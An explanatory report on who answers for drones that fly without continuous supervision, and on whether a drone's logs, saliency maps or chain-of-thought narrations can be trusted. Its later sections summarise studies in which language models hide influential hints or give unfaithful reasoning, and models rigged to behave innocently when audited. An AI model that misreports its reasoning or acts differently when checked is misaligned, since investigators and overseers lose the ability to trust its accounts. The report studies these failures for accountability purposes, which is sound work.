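# Accountability and explanation for drones that fly without continuous human supervision

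## What is an unsupervised drone, and what do accountability and explanation mean?

A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no pilot on board. For a long time, a pilot on the ground usually flew it with a radio controller. Software now does much of the flying, and some drones choose a route around an obstacle or a place to land while nobody is watching. Unsupervised operation is flight in which no person watches continuously or approves each decision, though a person may still set the mission or receive an alert when something goes wrong. The cases below are civil, though some armed drones can also select targets.

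When a flight like this hurts someone, people ask why the aircraft did that and who has to answer for it. A good answer to the first question does not necessarily answer the second. The Norwegian government, in *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Data Governance*, a policy chapter on drones, considers it essential that autonomous systems behave in a transparent and explainable way if people are to accept and trust them, especially in safety-critical uses. That may well be right, but it combines several claims, and we need to define some terms to separate them.

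### What the software decides

The word "decides" is shorthand when applied to a drone. It means that a program's output, rather than a person's command, determined what the drone did next. The program has roughly four jobs.

Perception turns raw data from cameras, lasers or radar into claims about the surroundings, such as that there is a cable ahead or that nobody is on a patch of grass. Much of the machine learning on a drone is used for this step, typically in the form of a neural network trained on labelled images. State estimation combines readings from instruments prone to different errors to work out where the aircraft is, how fast it is moving and how much energy the battery has left. Planning compares courses of action and picks one. Control turns the chosen path into motor speeds, many times a second. Neophytides (2026), in *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based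 Solution Development*, divides the onboard uses of AI along similar lines, but lists detect-and-avoid (noticing other aircraft and keeping clear of them) separately.

The joins between these jobs matter for everything that follows. Take a very simple planner that has to choose an emergency landing site. It might score each site $s$ like this and take the lowest score:

$$\text{risk}(s) = P(\text{power fails before } s)\cdot H_{\text{crash}} + P(\text{someone is at } s)\cdot H_{\text{landing}}$$

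Here $H_{\text{crash}}$ is the expected harm from an uncontrolled fall, and $H_{\text{landing}}$ is the harm from landing on a person. The planner doesn't process the camera image itself but uses a probability from the perception network. If that probability is wrong, the planner can calculate correctly and still send the aircraft to the wrong place. The question "why did it land there?" can therefore have two true answers: the site had the lowest score, and the network mistook an occupied site for an empty one. The first answer alone explains very little about what went wrong.

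### Who is watching

In remote piloting, a person steers the aircraft over a radio link. If the person responsible for the flight cannot see the aircraft directly, the flight is called beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). A BVLOS flight can still be supervised continuously, for example by a pilot who watches a live camera feed from 30 km away throughout the flight.

Automatic flight on a fixed route is different again, since a person chooses the turning points in advance and the software follows them. For example, the company Apian has repeatedly flown blood samples between Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London over two years; DroneXL's *Apian Drones Flew 13,000 NHS Items. One Render Shows the Blood Route* (2026) gives the total in its title. The software has little to decide on such a route when the flight goes as planned. But a fixed route doesn't determine how closely anyone watches,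 or what happens when the aircraft has to leave the route.

One person can also oversee many aircraft, and much of American drone delivery seems to be heading that way. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a profile from MIT Technology Review, describes the work of Trevor Wischnewsky, who oversees delivery drones over Dallas for the company Flytrex. He does not pilot the drones but monitors them from an operations centre, up to 10 at the busiest times, and steps in when needed. He brought one drone back when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. Software also handles part of the traffic between companies. In a company announcement carried by sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), Flytrex said that nearly 10,000 of its flights a month overlap with other operators' flights and are coordinated through an automated traffic service.

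This is a borderline case of unsupervised flight. If Wischnewsky split his attention evenly across 10 aircraft, each would get six seconds a minute. When Mims (2019) reported on Flytrex for the Wall Street Journal, the company had one person per drone. Its chief executive, Yariv Bash, expected one person to manage a dozen eventually, but thought that for at least the next decade a human would have to pay attention the entire time each drone was in the air. Seven years later, the ratio is close to what Bash expected. Whether his other prediction has held depends on what counts as paying attention.

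High delivery volumes put pressure on that ratio. Zipline, another delivery company, is seeking approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson, as Walsh (2026) reported in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*. Spread over 24 hours, that is about 90 departures a minute, and it is hard to picture a pilot for each. The Norwegian government regards autonomy combined with AI as a prerequisite for scaling drone operations. Developers of larger aircraft are moving more cautiously. NASA and the aircraft developer Wisk have tested one ground operator for three autonomous aircraft, but only in simulation, according to Ryan (2026) in *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*.

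The far end of the range is flight with no one watching. The Norwegian chapter describes drones with advanced navigation that can work without a constant connection in mountains, tunnels and disaster areas, and drones that inspect high-voltage equipment and adjust their own flight path according to what the camera picks up. Such flights may not yet be routine. Bolck, Merkli and colleagues, in *LINA's testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)*, still regard moving from technical progress to safe applications at scale as a major challenge. For now, the most common case in practice is probably light supervision, with stretches of flight that no one supervises.

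### A yardstick: EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates aviation safety in the EU, has a scale for this. It sorts systems by how much authority a person hands over. In the March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA set out six steps:

| Level | What the AI-based system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Augments the person's own abilities | Takes every decision and every action |
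| 1B | Helps the person select a decision or action | Takes every decision and every action |
| 2A | Carries out tasks under a preset division of labour, towards the person's goal | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
| 2B | Works jointly towards a shared goal, and the division of labour can shift in real time | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
| 3A | Makes decisions and performs actions | Safeguards the system through remote monitoring |
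| 3B | Makes non-supervised decisions and performs non-supervised actions | Is not involved |

The important boundary is between Levels 2B and 3A. Up to Level 2, the end user, meaning the person who works with the system during the operation, stays accountable for it, and EASA saw no need to change existing practice. At Level 3 the system has full authority, and EASA wrote only that future guidance would have to consider how this transfer of authority affects "the accountability scheme". The 2024 guidance did not cover Level 3, but a draft of the next issue does. EASA (2026) opened a consultation in June 2026 on this draft, which includes operations where the human end user is either remotely present or absent.

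The draft has not settled the question of responsibility. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) included among the questions a regulator might ask a company who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. It left the answer to the conference participants. An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft has two substitutes for continuous human monitoring. With remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. With delegated oversight, a separate system emulates the watchful human. Remote oversight works only if the alert reaches the person and the person's command reaches the drone.

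### An invented accident

Suppose one person oversees 20 delivery drones. One drone loses its link, and its battery fails. The drone can return to base, fly to a field 1.6 km away, or land on a playing field 0.4 km away. Its software classifies the playing field as empty and chooses it. But someone is there, and the drone injures them.

*Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 458 studies of what makes drone systems fail and how to prevent it. Network disconnection was the most frequently mentioned threat, with 330 mentions. The survey also describes energy shortage as a primary threat because flat batteries so often cut long missions short. The counts are of mentions in research, not accidents, so they show that engineers take the two failures seriously, but not how often they occur.

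The accident also shows a weakness in using EASA's levels to label a whole flight. On paper this drone is a 3A system, with a person as safeguard. Once the link drops, nobody can intervene, so the drone is in effect at 3B for the only decision that matters here. A company could therefore honestly describe its operation as supervised even if nobody was able to supervise the drone during the minute a court would later examine.

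### Accountability, responsibility, liability

People tend to use these words interchangeably in everyday speech. This report distinguishes them because an explanation may help with one and be useless for another.

Accountability is a relation in which a person or organisation must answer to a body that can ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences. Suppose the aviation authority summons the operator (the company that runs the drone operation, not the maker of the aircraft or its software), asks why one person was in charge of 20 aircraft, finds the answer inadequate and suspends the service. The authority has then held the operator accountable, even if nobody compensates the injured person.

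Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. Compensation can be paid without anyone answering questions about what happened. If local law makes operators pay regardless of fault, an insurer might pay the injured person within a month, and nobody would need to find out how the software classified the field.

Someone is morally responsible for an outcome if it would be fair to blame them for it. Roughly, this means they knew, or should have known, what could happen, and could have acted otherwise. An engineer who knew that the network did badly with people lying on grass, and kept quiet, would be morally responsible even if no regulator or court ever heard of it. The person overseeing the 20 drones might bear no moral responsibility, because they had no way to reach the aircraft.

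On these definitions the drone can't be accountable. An authority can ground it, but the operator bears the loss. It can supply evidence to the people who question the operator or the maker. There is also a case for examining decisions made before the landing. Eding Yi, in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), asks who gives a machine the authority to choose a new route in mid-air, and argues that certifying the machine is not enough unless someone also defines the authority under which it operates. In the invented accident, somebody approved a rule that lets the software pick a playing field and, unlike the overseer, had plenty of time to think.

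### Explanations: for whom, and when

EASA defines explainability as a system's capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at a suitable time, about how it produces its results. An explanation is one piece of such information. A drone maker can therefore build a system with this capability and still give the wrong explanation to the wrong person, or give it too late.

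Before a flight, an explanation is a prediction of how the drone will behave. The certifier, who decides whether the system may fly, wants to know its limits, including what EASA calls the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which developers designed and tested a machine-learning component. The operator wants a plainer statement, such as "with no link and a weak battery, it will land on the nearest ground it classifies as clear". An operator who had read that sentence might have marked the playing fields as off limits on a map.

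During the flight there are only seconds to spare, so an explanation has to be short enough to act on. Normally it goes to the overseer. In the hypothetical accident, the link to the overseer is lost, so the drone could reach only the bystander, with a siren or a spoken warning. The bystander doesn't need a reason at that point, so a warning such as "Landing here, move away" would be enough.

After an accident, there is more time to explain what happened, and people demand more from the explanation. An investigator needs to find the cause to prevent another accident, and will want the sensor data and the inner workings of the model. A court wants to know whether somebody breached a duty or whether a defect caused the injury, and needs an account that a judge can follow and the other side can challenge. The injured person may want only to be told what happened, in plain words.

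EASA's list of those who need explanations includes the certification authority, the safety investigator, the engineers and the end user, but not the bystander or the court. The omission is understandable because EASA's job is aircraft safety, though bystanders and courts have the most at stake in who answers for an injury. The Norwegian government wants methods that make algorithms interpretable to the general public as well as to technical people.

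### The missing witness

When a human pilot lands an aircraft on someone, investigators can ask the pilot why. The pilot may misremember or lie, but still had reasons. Investigators can ask what else the pilot considered and confront them with the radar track.

In the invented accident, nobody can testify to why the aircraft chose that field that afternoon, because neither the overseer nor the engineers took part in the choice. The overseer can describe what the screen showed until the link dropped, and the engineers can describe how they built the software and what it did in tests. The remaining evidence is whatever the flight recorder kept of the sensor data, decisions and commands it stores so that people can reconstruct the flight, and whatever account the software can produce of its own decision.

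Investigators and courts would then rely on logs and software-generated explanations where they used to rely on testimony. A log of the battery voltage at a given second is a measurement, while a sentence such as "chose the playing field because it was empty and within range" is an interpretation that another piece of software produced. That sentence could read just as smoothly if the real cause were different.

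## What can a drone report about why it acted, and can the report be believed?

After the hypothetical accident, the operator could give investigators a flight log, the planner's figures, the detector's confidence scores, a heat map of what the camera network responded to, and perhaps a paragraph in English. All of these can pass as explanations, but they differ in faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. Faithfulness has little to do with clarity, so a judge may be unable to use a faithful table of raw numbers and may be misled by a clear paragraph that names the wrong cause.

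### Recorded data and the ethical black box

Most drones, especially industrial ones, log flight data during missions, as Tan et al. (2025) note in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*. These logs typically record time-stamped position, speed, battery voltage and motor commands. In the accident, such a log would show when the link dropped, how fast the battery was failing and when the aircraft turned towards the playing field. It wouldn't show why the aircraft turned there rather than towards the farther field, unless the designers had set it up to record what the planner was comparing.

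In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Lab and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would store sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that the recorder would be critical for discovering why and how a robot caused an accident.

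*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) went further and claimed that, in robots with an "ethical governor" (a module that does the robot's ethical reasoning), the recorder would let an investigator discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". The claim is plausible if that module works in explicit steps, because the stored steps are the reason for the decision. A camera network has no such steps. Its internal state is a huge array of numbers. Saving it would let engineers replay the decision, which is very useful, but nobody could work out the reason by reading the numbers.

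Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a draft open standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. By then the project had built and tested model recorders for small robots such as the e-puck, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The draft covers robots that interact directly with people, but most of the design would apply to a drone. The recorder logs sensor readings, motor commands, the motors' actual positions and the robot's decisions, with dates and times. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

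A recorder could meet the draft and still hold no images and no reasons, because the fields for sensors, camera images and decisions are all optional. The draft represents a decision as a four-digit code, followed by a text field for the reason, which may be empty. The manufacturer or operator chooses what the codes mean.

The draft's suggested recording intervals are also too long for a drone. Saving motor and sensor values every two seconds and camera images perhaps every ten is reasonable for a slow indoor robot. But a drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover the 400 metres to the playing field in about 27 seconds, so the recorder would keep only two or three pictures of the approach and might miss the image that led to the landing.

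Each record also carries a checksum, a short code computed from its contents. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic one, which would catch accidental damage. But someone who altered a record on purpose could compute a new checksum to match, and the company under investigation may well have the recorder after an accident.

Even a full log is hard to interpret without some idea of what to look for. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) compared three ways of finding logic flaws in 50 flight logs from two open-source autopilots. Half of the logs contained a confirmed flaw. The best analyser started from a hypothesis about the possible flaw and caught 19 of the 25, with 3 false alarms. Without the hypothesis, it caught 18, with 11 false alarms. An older method, which learns patterns in features such as velocity and acceleration, caught only 4. This is probably because a drone with a logic flaw can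 fly smoothly to the wrong place, as the drone in the invented accident did.

A more ambitious approach builds the record into the decision software. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a system called TRACE, which also documents why it chose an action over the alternatives. In the reported experiments, TRACE added less than a millisecond of computing time and reached 98.6% "evidence traceability", which measures whether investigators can follow a decision back to its evidence. That evidence could still be wrong, for example if the camera network made a bad estimate.

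### What the planner compared

Suppose the recorder did keep the planner's inputs. The planner uses the landing-site formula from earlier, with a weight of 100 on failing to reach the site and 200 on landing on a person:

$$\text{cost} = 100\cdot P(\text{site not reached}) + 200\cdot P(\text{person at site})$$

With invented numbers, the three options look like this:

| Option | Chance of not reaching it | Chance that a person is there | Cost |
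|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | 0.60 | 0.00 | 60 |
| Field, 1.6 km away | 0.15 | 0.02 | 19 |
| Playing field, 0.4 km away | 0.01 | 0.07 | 15 |

The playing field has the lowest cost, so the drone lands there. This is a complete and faithful account of the planner, and anyone can check it by hand. But it doesn't explain where the 0.07 came from or why the weight on people was 200.

A counterfactual explanation helps with this. It is a statement of what would have had to differ for the system to decide otherwise. Call the person estimate for the playing field $p$ and leave everything else alone. The field wins if

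$$1 + 200p > 19, \quad\text{that is, if } p > 0.09.$$

Now keep the estimates and call the weight on people $w$. The field wins if

$$15 + 0.02w < 1 + 0.07w, \quad\text{that is, if } w > 280.$$

The threshold of 0.09 points to the detector, because there was a person on the grass and a slightly higher estimate would have sent the drone elsewhere. The threshold of 280 points to a number that somebody entered, possibly months earlier, to set how bad landing on a person is compared with falling out of the sky.

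The third counterfactual is that the planner would have chosen the field if it had estimated the chance of not reaching it at below 0.11 instead of at 0.15, which points to the battery model. All three counterfactuals are true, and the arithmetic can't show which number was wrong. Finding out requires evidence from outside the planner, such as tests of the detector and the battery, and a record of who chose the weights and why.

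This planner is easy to read because it has only two terms. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are meant to keep more complicated behaviour readable. These programs explicitly store their beliefs, their goals and the goals they have committed to, which are called intentions. Mualla, Najjar and colleagues (2019) sketched one for delivery drones in *Towards Explainability for a Civilian UAV Fleet Management using an Agent-based Approach*. Their example drone has two parcels and 22 minutes of battery. A townhouse and a school are each 20 minutes away, but only the school has a charger, and the drone's stored intention is to deliver to the school. Anyone who reads this record can work out why. Mualla and colleagues had not yet tested the concept.

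Software can also assemble the reason for an action. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes an agent that stores its goals as a tree, with alternative ways of reaching each goal as branches. To explain an action, the program collects the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that held or failed, and the agent's preferences among the available options.

In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. When asked "why did you get your own card?", the program lists six factors, including that a colleague with a better coffee machine was out. When asked why the agent got its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the program keeps only the two factors that bear on that choice: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it.

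The same method works for the accident. To explain why the drone chose the playing field instead of the field, we can leave out return to base. The playing field was 14 points better on the chance of getting there and 10 points worse on the chance of hitting someone, so it scored 4 points higher overall.

Like the simple planner, a BDI agent takes its inputs as given, so it can't explain how it came to believe that "the playing field is clear". *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explicitly assigns executive decisions, such as choosing the next waypoint, to a BDI agent and narrower jobs, such as classifying images, to neural networks. The readable part of the explanation covers how the agent used the camera network's output, but not how the network produced it.

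If the maker won't open the software, investigators can still get counterfactuals by experiment, for example by rerunning the situation in a simulator with one thing changed. Stefik, Youngblood and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, used counterfactual experiments to work out what each of two AI-controlled delivery drones was good at, and based their "why" explanations on the results. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies a similar method to failures of a simulated car, without looking inside its neural controller. A sufficient explanation gives conditions that are enough to produce the failure, and a necessary one gives conditions without which it would not have happened. For the playing field, the simulator would have to reproduce accurately how a person on grass appears in that camera's images under that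 light, which is hard.

### Confidence scores and warnings about unfamiliar input

The detector's score of 0.07 is also a kind of report. The network's last step converts its internal scores into a number between 0 and 1. That number can be read as a 7% chance that someone is on the site only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 7% of all sites with this score have someone on them. Engineers can check calibration on test images, but the result holds only for similar images. If few of the test images showed people lying down, a score of 0.07 for a person lying on grass could be badly wrong.

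If the score was instead calibrated, the detector worked correctly, and this was one of the seven in a hundred such landings where the site is not empty, a risk the weights allowed. The drone's software would still have recorded the site as "empty" if its cut-off for that label was above 0.07, and the label would not show the risk that somebody had approved.

A separate program can warn that the input lies outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). One common tool is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal data and rebuild it. If it rebuilds an input badly, that input probably differs from its training data.

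*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) used an autoencoder on drones' control signals to detect uncertain behaviour in flight, and did so very accurately. Uncertain decisions sometimes led to safety violations, but a "non-negligible proportion" of unsafe states came with no sign of uncertainty. The invented accident could easily belong to that group, since the drone flew straight to the playing field and landed. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that the system was working within its limits. A warning shows that something was unfamiliar, but not what it was or whether it affected the decision.

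### What the camera network responded to

To explain the 0.07 itself, engineers would probably reach for a saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that most affected the network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one input changes slightly. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, illustrate it with a model that has only two inputs:

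$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Here the gradient is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, and it explains the model completely. Near any one image, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model, and the gradient gives the weights of that model. LIME gets similar weights by making many altered copies of the input, measuring how the output changes, and fitting a linear model to the results.

Another method, SHAP, uses Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are regions of the image and the winnings are the detector's output. The share of region $i$ is

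$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all regions, $S$ is any group of regions that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the network sees only the regions in $S$. The formula averages what region $i$ adds over every order in which the regions could appear.

For instance, the playing-field image can be split into a pale shape, which is the person, and the grass around it. The detector might give 0.05 with both regions hidden, 0.25 with only the shape visible, 0.01 with only the grass visible, and 0.07 with both visible. The shape adds 0.20 if it is revealed first and 0.06 if it is revealed second, so its share is the average, 0.13. The same method gives the grass a share of −0.11. The two shares add up to 0.02, which is the rise from 0.05 to 0.07.

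An engineer would learn from this that the shape raised the estimate and the grass brought it most of the way back down. But neither number shows the 0.09 at which the drone would have gone elsewhere. Neither reflects the weight of 200 either, because that weight is in the planner and the map covers only the network.

People also tend to read too much into these maps. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a program to steer a simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. They computed how sensitive the score of the program's best action was to each input. Sensitivity to the zone's coordinates peaked as the aircraft passed close by, which they interpreted as heightened awareness of the zone. But in the set-up they describe, the zone sits in the middle of the grid. If the zone never moved during training,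 the program could not have learned what its coordinates meant, and high sensitivity to them may have little to do with avoiding the zone.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests to catch maps that don't depend on what the network learned. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, which destroys everything it has learned, and compared the new map with the old. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels. A useful map should change a lot in both cases. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, turned out not to depend on the model's parameters. Such a map can still look convincing, because if it traces the edges in the image, a viewer will recognise the outline of a person and assume that the network did too.

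*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the random-weights test depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version, so a failure doesn't discredit a method in every setting. The paper also raised a more basic problem: nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Still, a drone maker who wants to show such maps to an investigator could at least run the checks first. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted them to object detectors, the kind of network that would look for people on a landing site.

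A developer can also rig an explanation. LIME and SHAP both probe a model with altered inputs, which often look unlike any real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that exploited this difference. One model decided real cases by race but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked like a probe, so the explanations described the harmless rule. Researchers are still working on defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). The attack requires a dishonest developer, so it is little evidence about the reliability of ordinary attribution maps. Still, an investigator who gets an attribution from the developer should also test the model on real images.

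### Narration by a language model

Language models can now put all of this into sentences, and some already help fly drones. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) mentions TypeFly, a system in which a user describes a task and a language model writes short programs that fly the drone to carry it out.

A language model can describe a flight afterwards from the log, and anyone with the log can check that description. Or it can take part in the decision and write out its reasoning before it acts, which is called a chain of thought. This text may not explain the action, even though it looks like the cause because it comes first.

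Even a narrator with the full log has to choose what to mention, because three different counterfactuals about the accident are true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied how language models explain refused requests when several rules each justify the refusal. Five open-weight models (ones that anybody can download) most often cited a rule about writing to unknown domains, though it was never the first rule to apply. The models tended to cite striking reasons. A narrator that did the same might give a true account that attributes the accident to the failing battery and leaves out the weight on people.

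A deeper problem is that a chain of thought may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, changing a stated step in a faithful chain should be able to change the answer, the answer should depend on the stated steps, and the text should include every critical cause. They add that the steps should be sound, though a model that reasons badly can still report its reasoning faithfully.

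Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. Its chain of thought lists no obstacles ahead, so the engineers look for the wrong fault. The researchers also had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. Of the 37 on autonomous systems, 14 relied on the chain of thought as an account of how the model worked.

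Researchers usually test whether a model reports what influenced its answer by planting a hint. They ask a question, ask it again with a suggested answer added, and check whether the model mentions the hint when it switches to that answer. In early tests in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an operator who kept only the answers would lose most of the acknowledgments. These figures are fairly uncertain, because Young had earlier found that three ways of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

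Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, looked only at final answers, and also counted how often models credited a suggestion that had made no difference. They asked each question once with a user's suggestion and then four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer the first time and at most once in the four reruns. Nine of eleven leading models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also credited the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference, so its statements were almost useless for telling whether a suggestion had influenced it.

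Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model on the outcomes of such reruns, which raised its balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86, where guessing would score 0.50. The trained model still got about one response in six wrong, and they advise using reruns alongside such statements when the stakes are high.

Drones may be a harder case than these tests, because they get most of their information through instruments. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*. They placed a preference either in the user's message or in data returned by a software tool, and either stated it outright or left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails. Every model's reasoning text recorded the decision to follow the preference less often when it came through the tool, and also less often when the model had to infer it.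 Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record the decision more often. The preferences concerned subjects such as politics and ethics, so extending the result to camera images is a guess.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, think that hint tests are too harsh. A text has to compress an enormous computation, so a missing hint may show only that the account is incomplete. When they allowed the models more computation, mentions of the hint rose to 90% in some settings, and many texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful, but after an accident, an incomplete account may leave out the factor that the investigator needs.

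The investigator may not get the full text of a model's reasoning. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro provide only a summary of their reasoning, and other researchers have found such summaries unfaithful to the full reasoning.

All of this concerns questions with written answers. Driving models that take in camera images, write a reason and then produce a path are closer to flight. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the reason a model had written, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how much more the path moved than it did after a harmless paraphrase. For scale, they compared this with how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

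In two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the text's meaning had on average about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler had about 16% of that effect. So the presence of text affected these models more than its meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5, from the chipmaker Nvidia, was more sensitive to meaning, at 14% to 19%.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited reasons matched the paths. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes on one data set. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The measure may account for some of that mismatch, since a car that steers left around a parked truck on a right-hand bend can still end up farther to the right.

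AutoVLA's text describes its path well but hardly influences it. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence on its path, even though it describes the path badly. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found the same difference between ORION and Alpamayo-1.5. An operator who shows that a stated reason matches a decision therefore hasn't proved that the reason caused it.

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, placed stationary obstacles in front of Alpamayo-1.5 in simulation. A simple decoder could detect almost perfectly from the network's internal data whether an obstacle was there, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. In separate tests on recorded drives, the car's recent speed influenced how far it planned to go far more than the camera images or the reasoning text did.

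They also turned a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead from lengthwise to sideways. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. The comparison is imperfect because turning the vehicle also changed the image, and most plans at that range already involved braking nearly to a stop. Even so, someone who read only the text would think the model had made a very different decision.

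Drones may do better than these cars, but a maker would have to run the same kind of test to show it. Until then, investigators can use a narrated reason as a lead and check it against the log and a rerun.

### Using models that need no explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is a mistake. In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell which cases those are.

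Rudin argues that readable models often perform no worse than complicated ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities. In her best-known example, a few rules about age and criminal record predicted whether someone would be arrested again about as well as a complicated commercial product did. She is answering the standard objection that readable models perform worse. Mehmeti and colleagues, for example, write that simpler models may overlook critical aspects of air traffic control.

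She seems to be right about the drone's planner, which compares three sites on two estimates each. It's hard to see what a neural network would add. A maker who used one anyway would give up an explanation that anyone can check, and should have to show what was gained in return.

Nobody can write a short rule that turns a camera image into "person" or "no person", because a 12-megapixel colour photo contains 36 million numbers and none of them means anything alone. Rudin recognised this and pointed to networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples from training. Other networks produce the map of which parts of the image mattered as part of their own calculation, so no separate method has to estimate it afterwards. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier of this type, whose maps did change when the researchers randomised its weights.

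A network that compares image parts with stored examples might report that the pale shape on the playing field resembled a patch of dry grass. That would explain the mistake more faithfully than a heat map drawn afterwards, and an engineer could act on it, but it wouldn't have stopped the drone from landing. Investigators also couldn't tell from one report whether the detector makes this mistake often, so they would still have to test it on many images of people lying on grass.

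## Do explanations help to show that a drone kept to its mission?

Most unsupervised flights end without an accident, so nobody investigates them. The aviation authority still wants to know whether the operator stayed within the permission it gave, which covered only a particular kind of flight.

In the EU, an operator generally needs an authorisation for riskier operations, such as deliveries beyond visual line of sight. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the authority that issues it specifies where the operator may fly, within what limits, and with what precautions. The operator must follow those terms on every flight, keep the records the authorisation requires, and give the authority's inspectors access to its data.

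The need to show that a drone kept to its mission doesn't imply that the drone must be able to explain itself. The operator has permission for a bounded mission, and nobody watches the drone carry it out, so the operator can show compliance only with what the drone leaves behind. But that can be a record of where the drone went, without any account of why.

The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) cites a definition of accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision complied with "procedural and substantive standards" and to hold someone responsible if it did not. A substantive standard concerns what the drone did, such as whether it stayed below a certain height, which a position log can usually show. A procedural standard concerns how the decision was made. If the software must check a site for people before descending, a time-stamped log entry can show that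 the check ran. The survey also cites the political scientist Richard Mulgan for the stronger claim that accountability requires explanations of actions, but the people who are accountable for the flight can give those explanations, so the aircraft doesn't have to.

### Turning limits into arithmetic

Engineers can write many limits in signal temporal logic, a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that engineers can also calculate a number for how well a path satisfies a rule. This number is called robustness, but "margin" is clearer.

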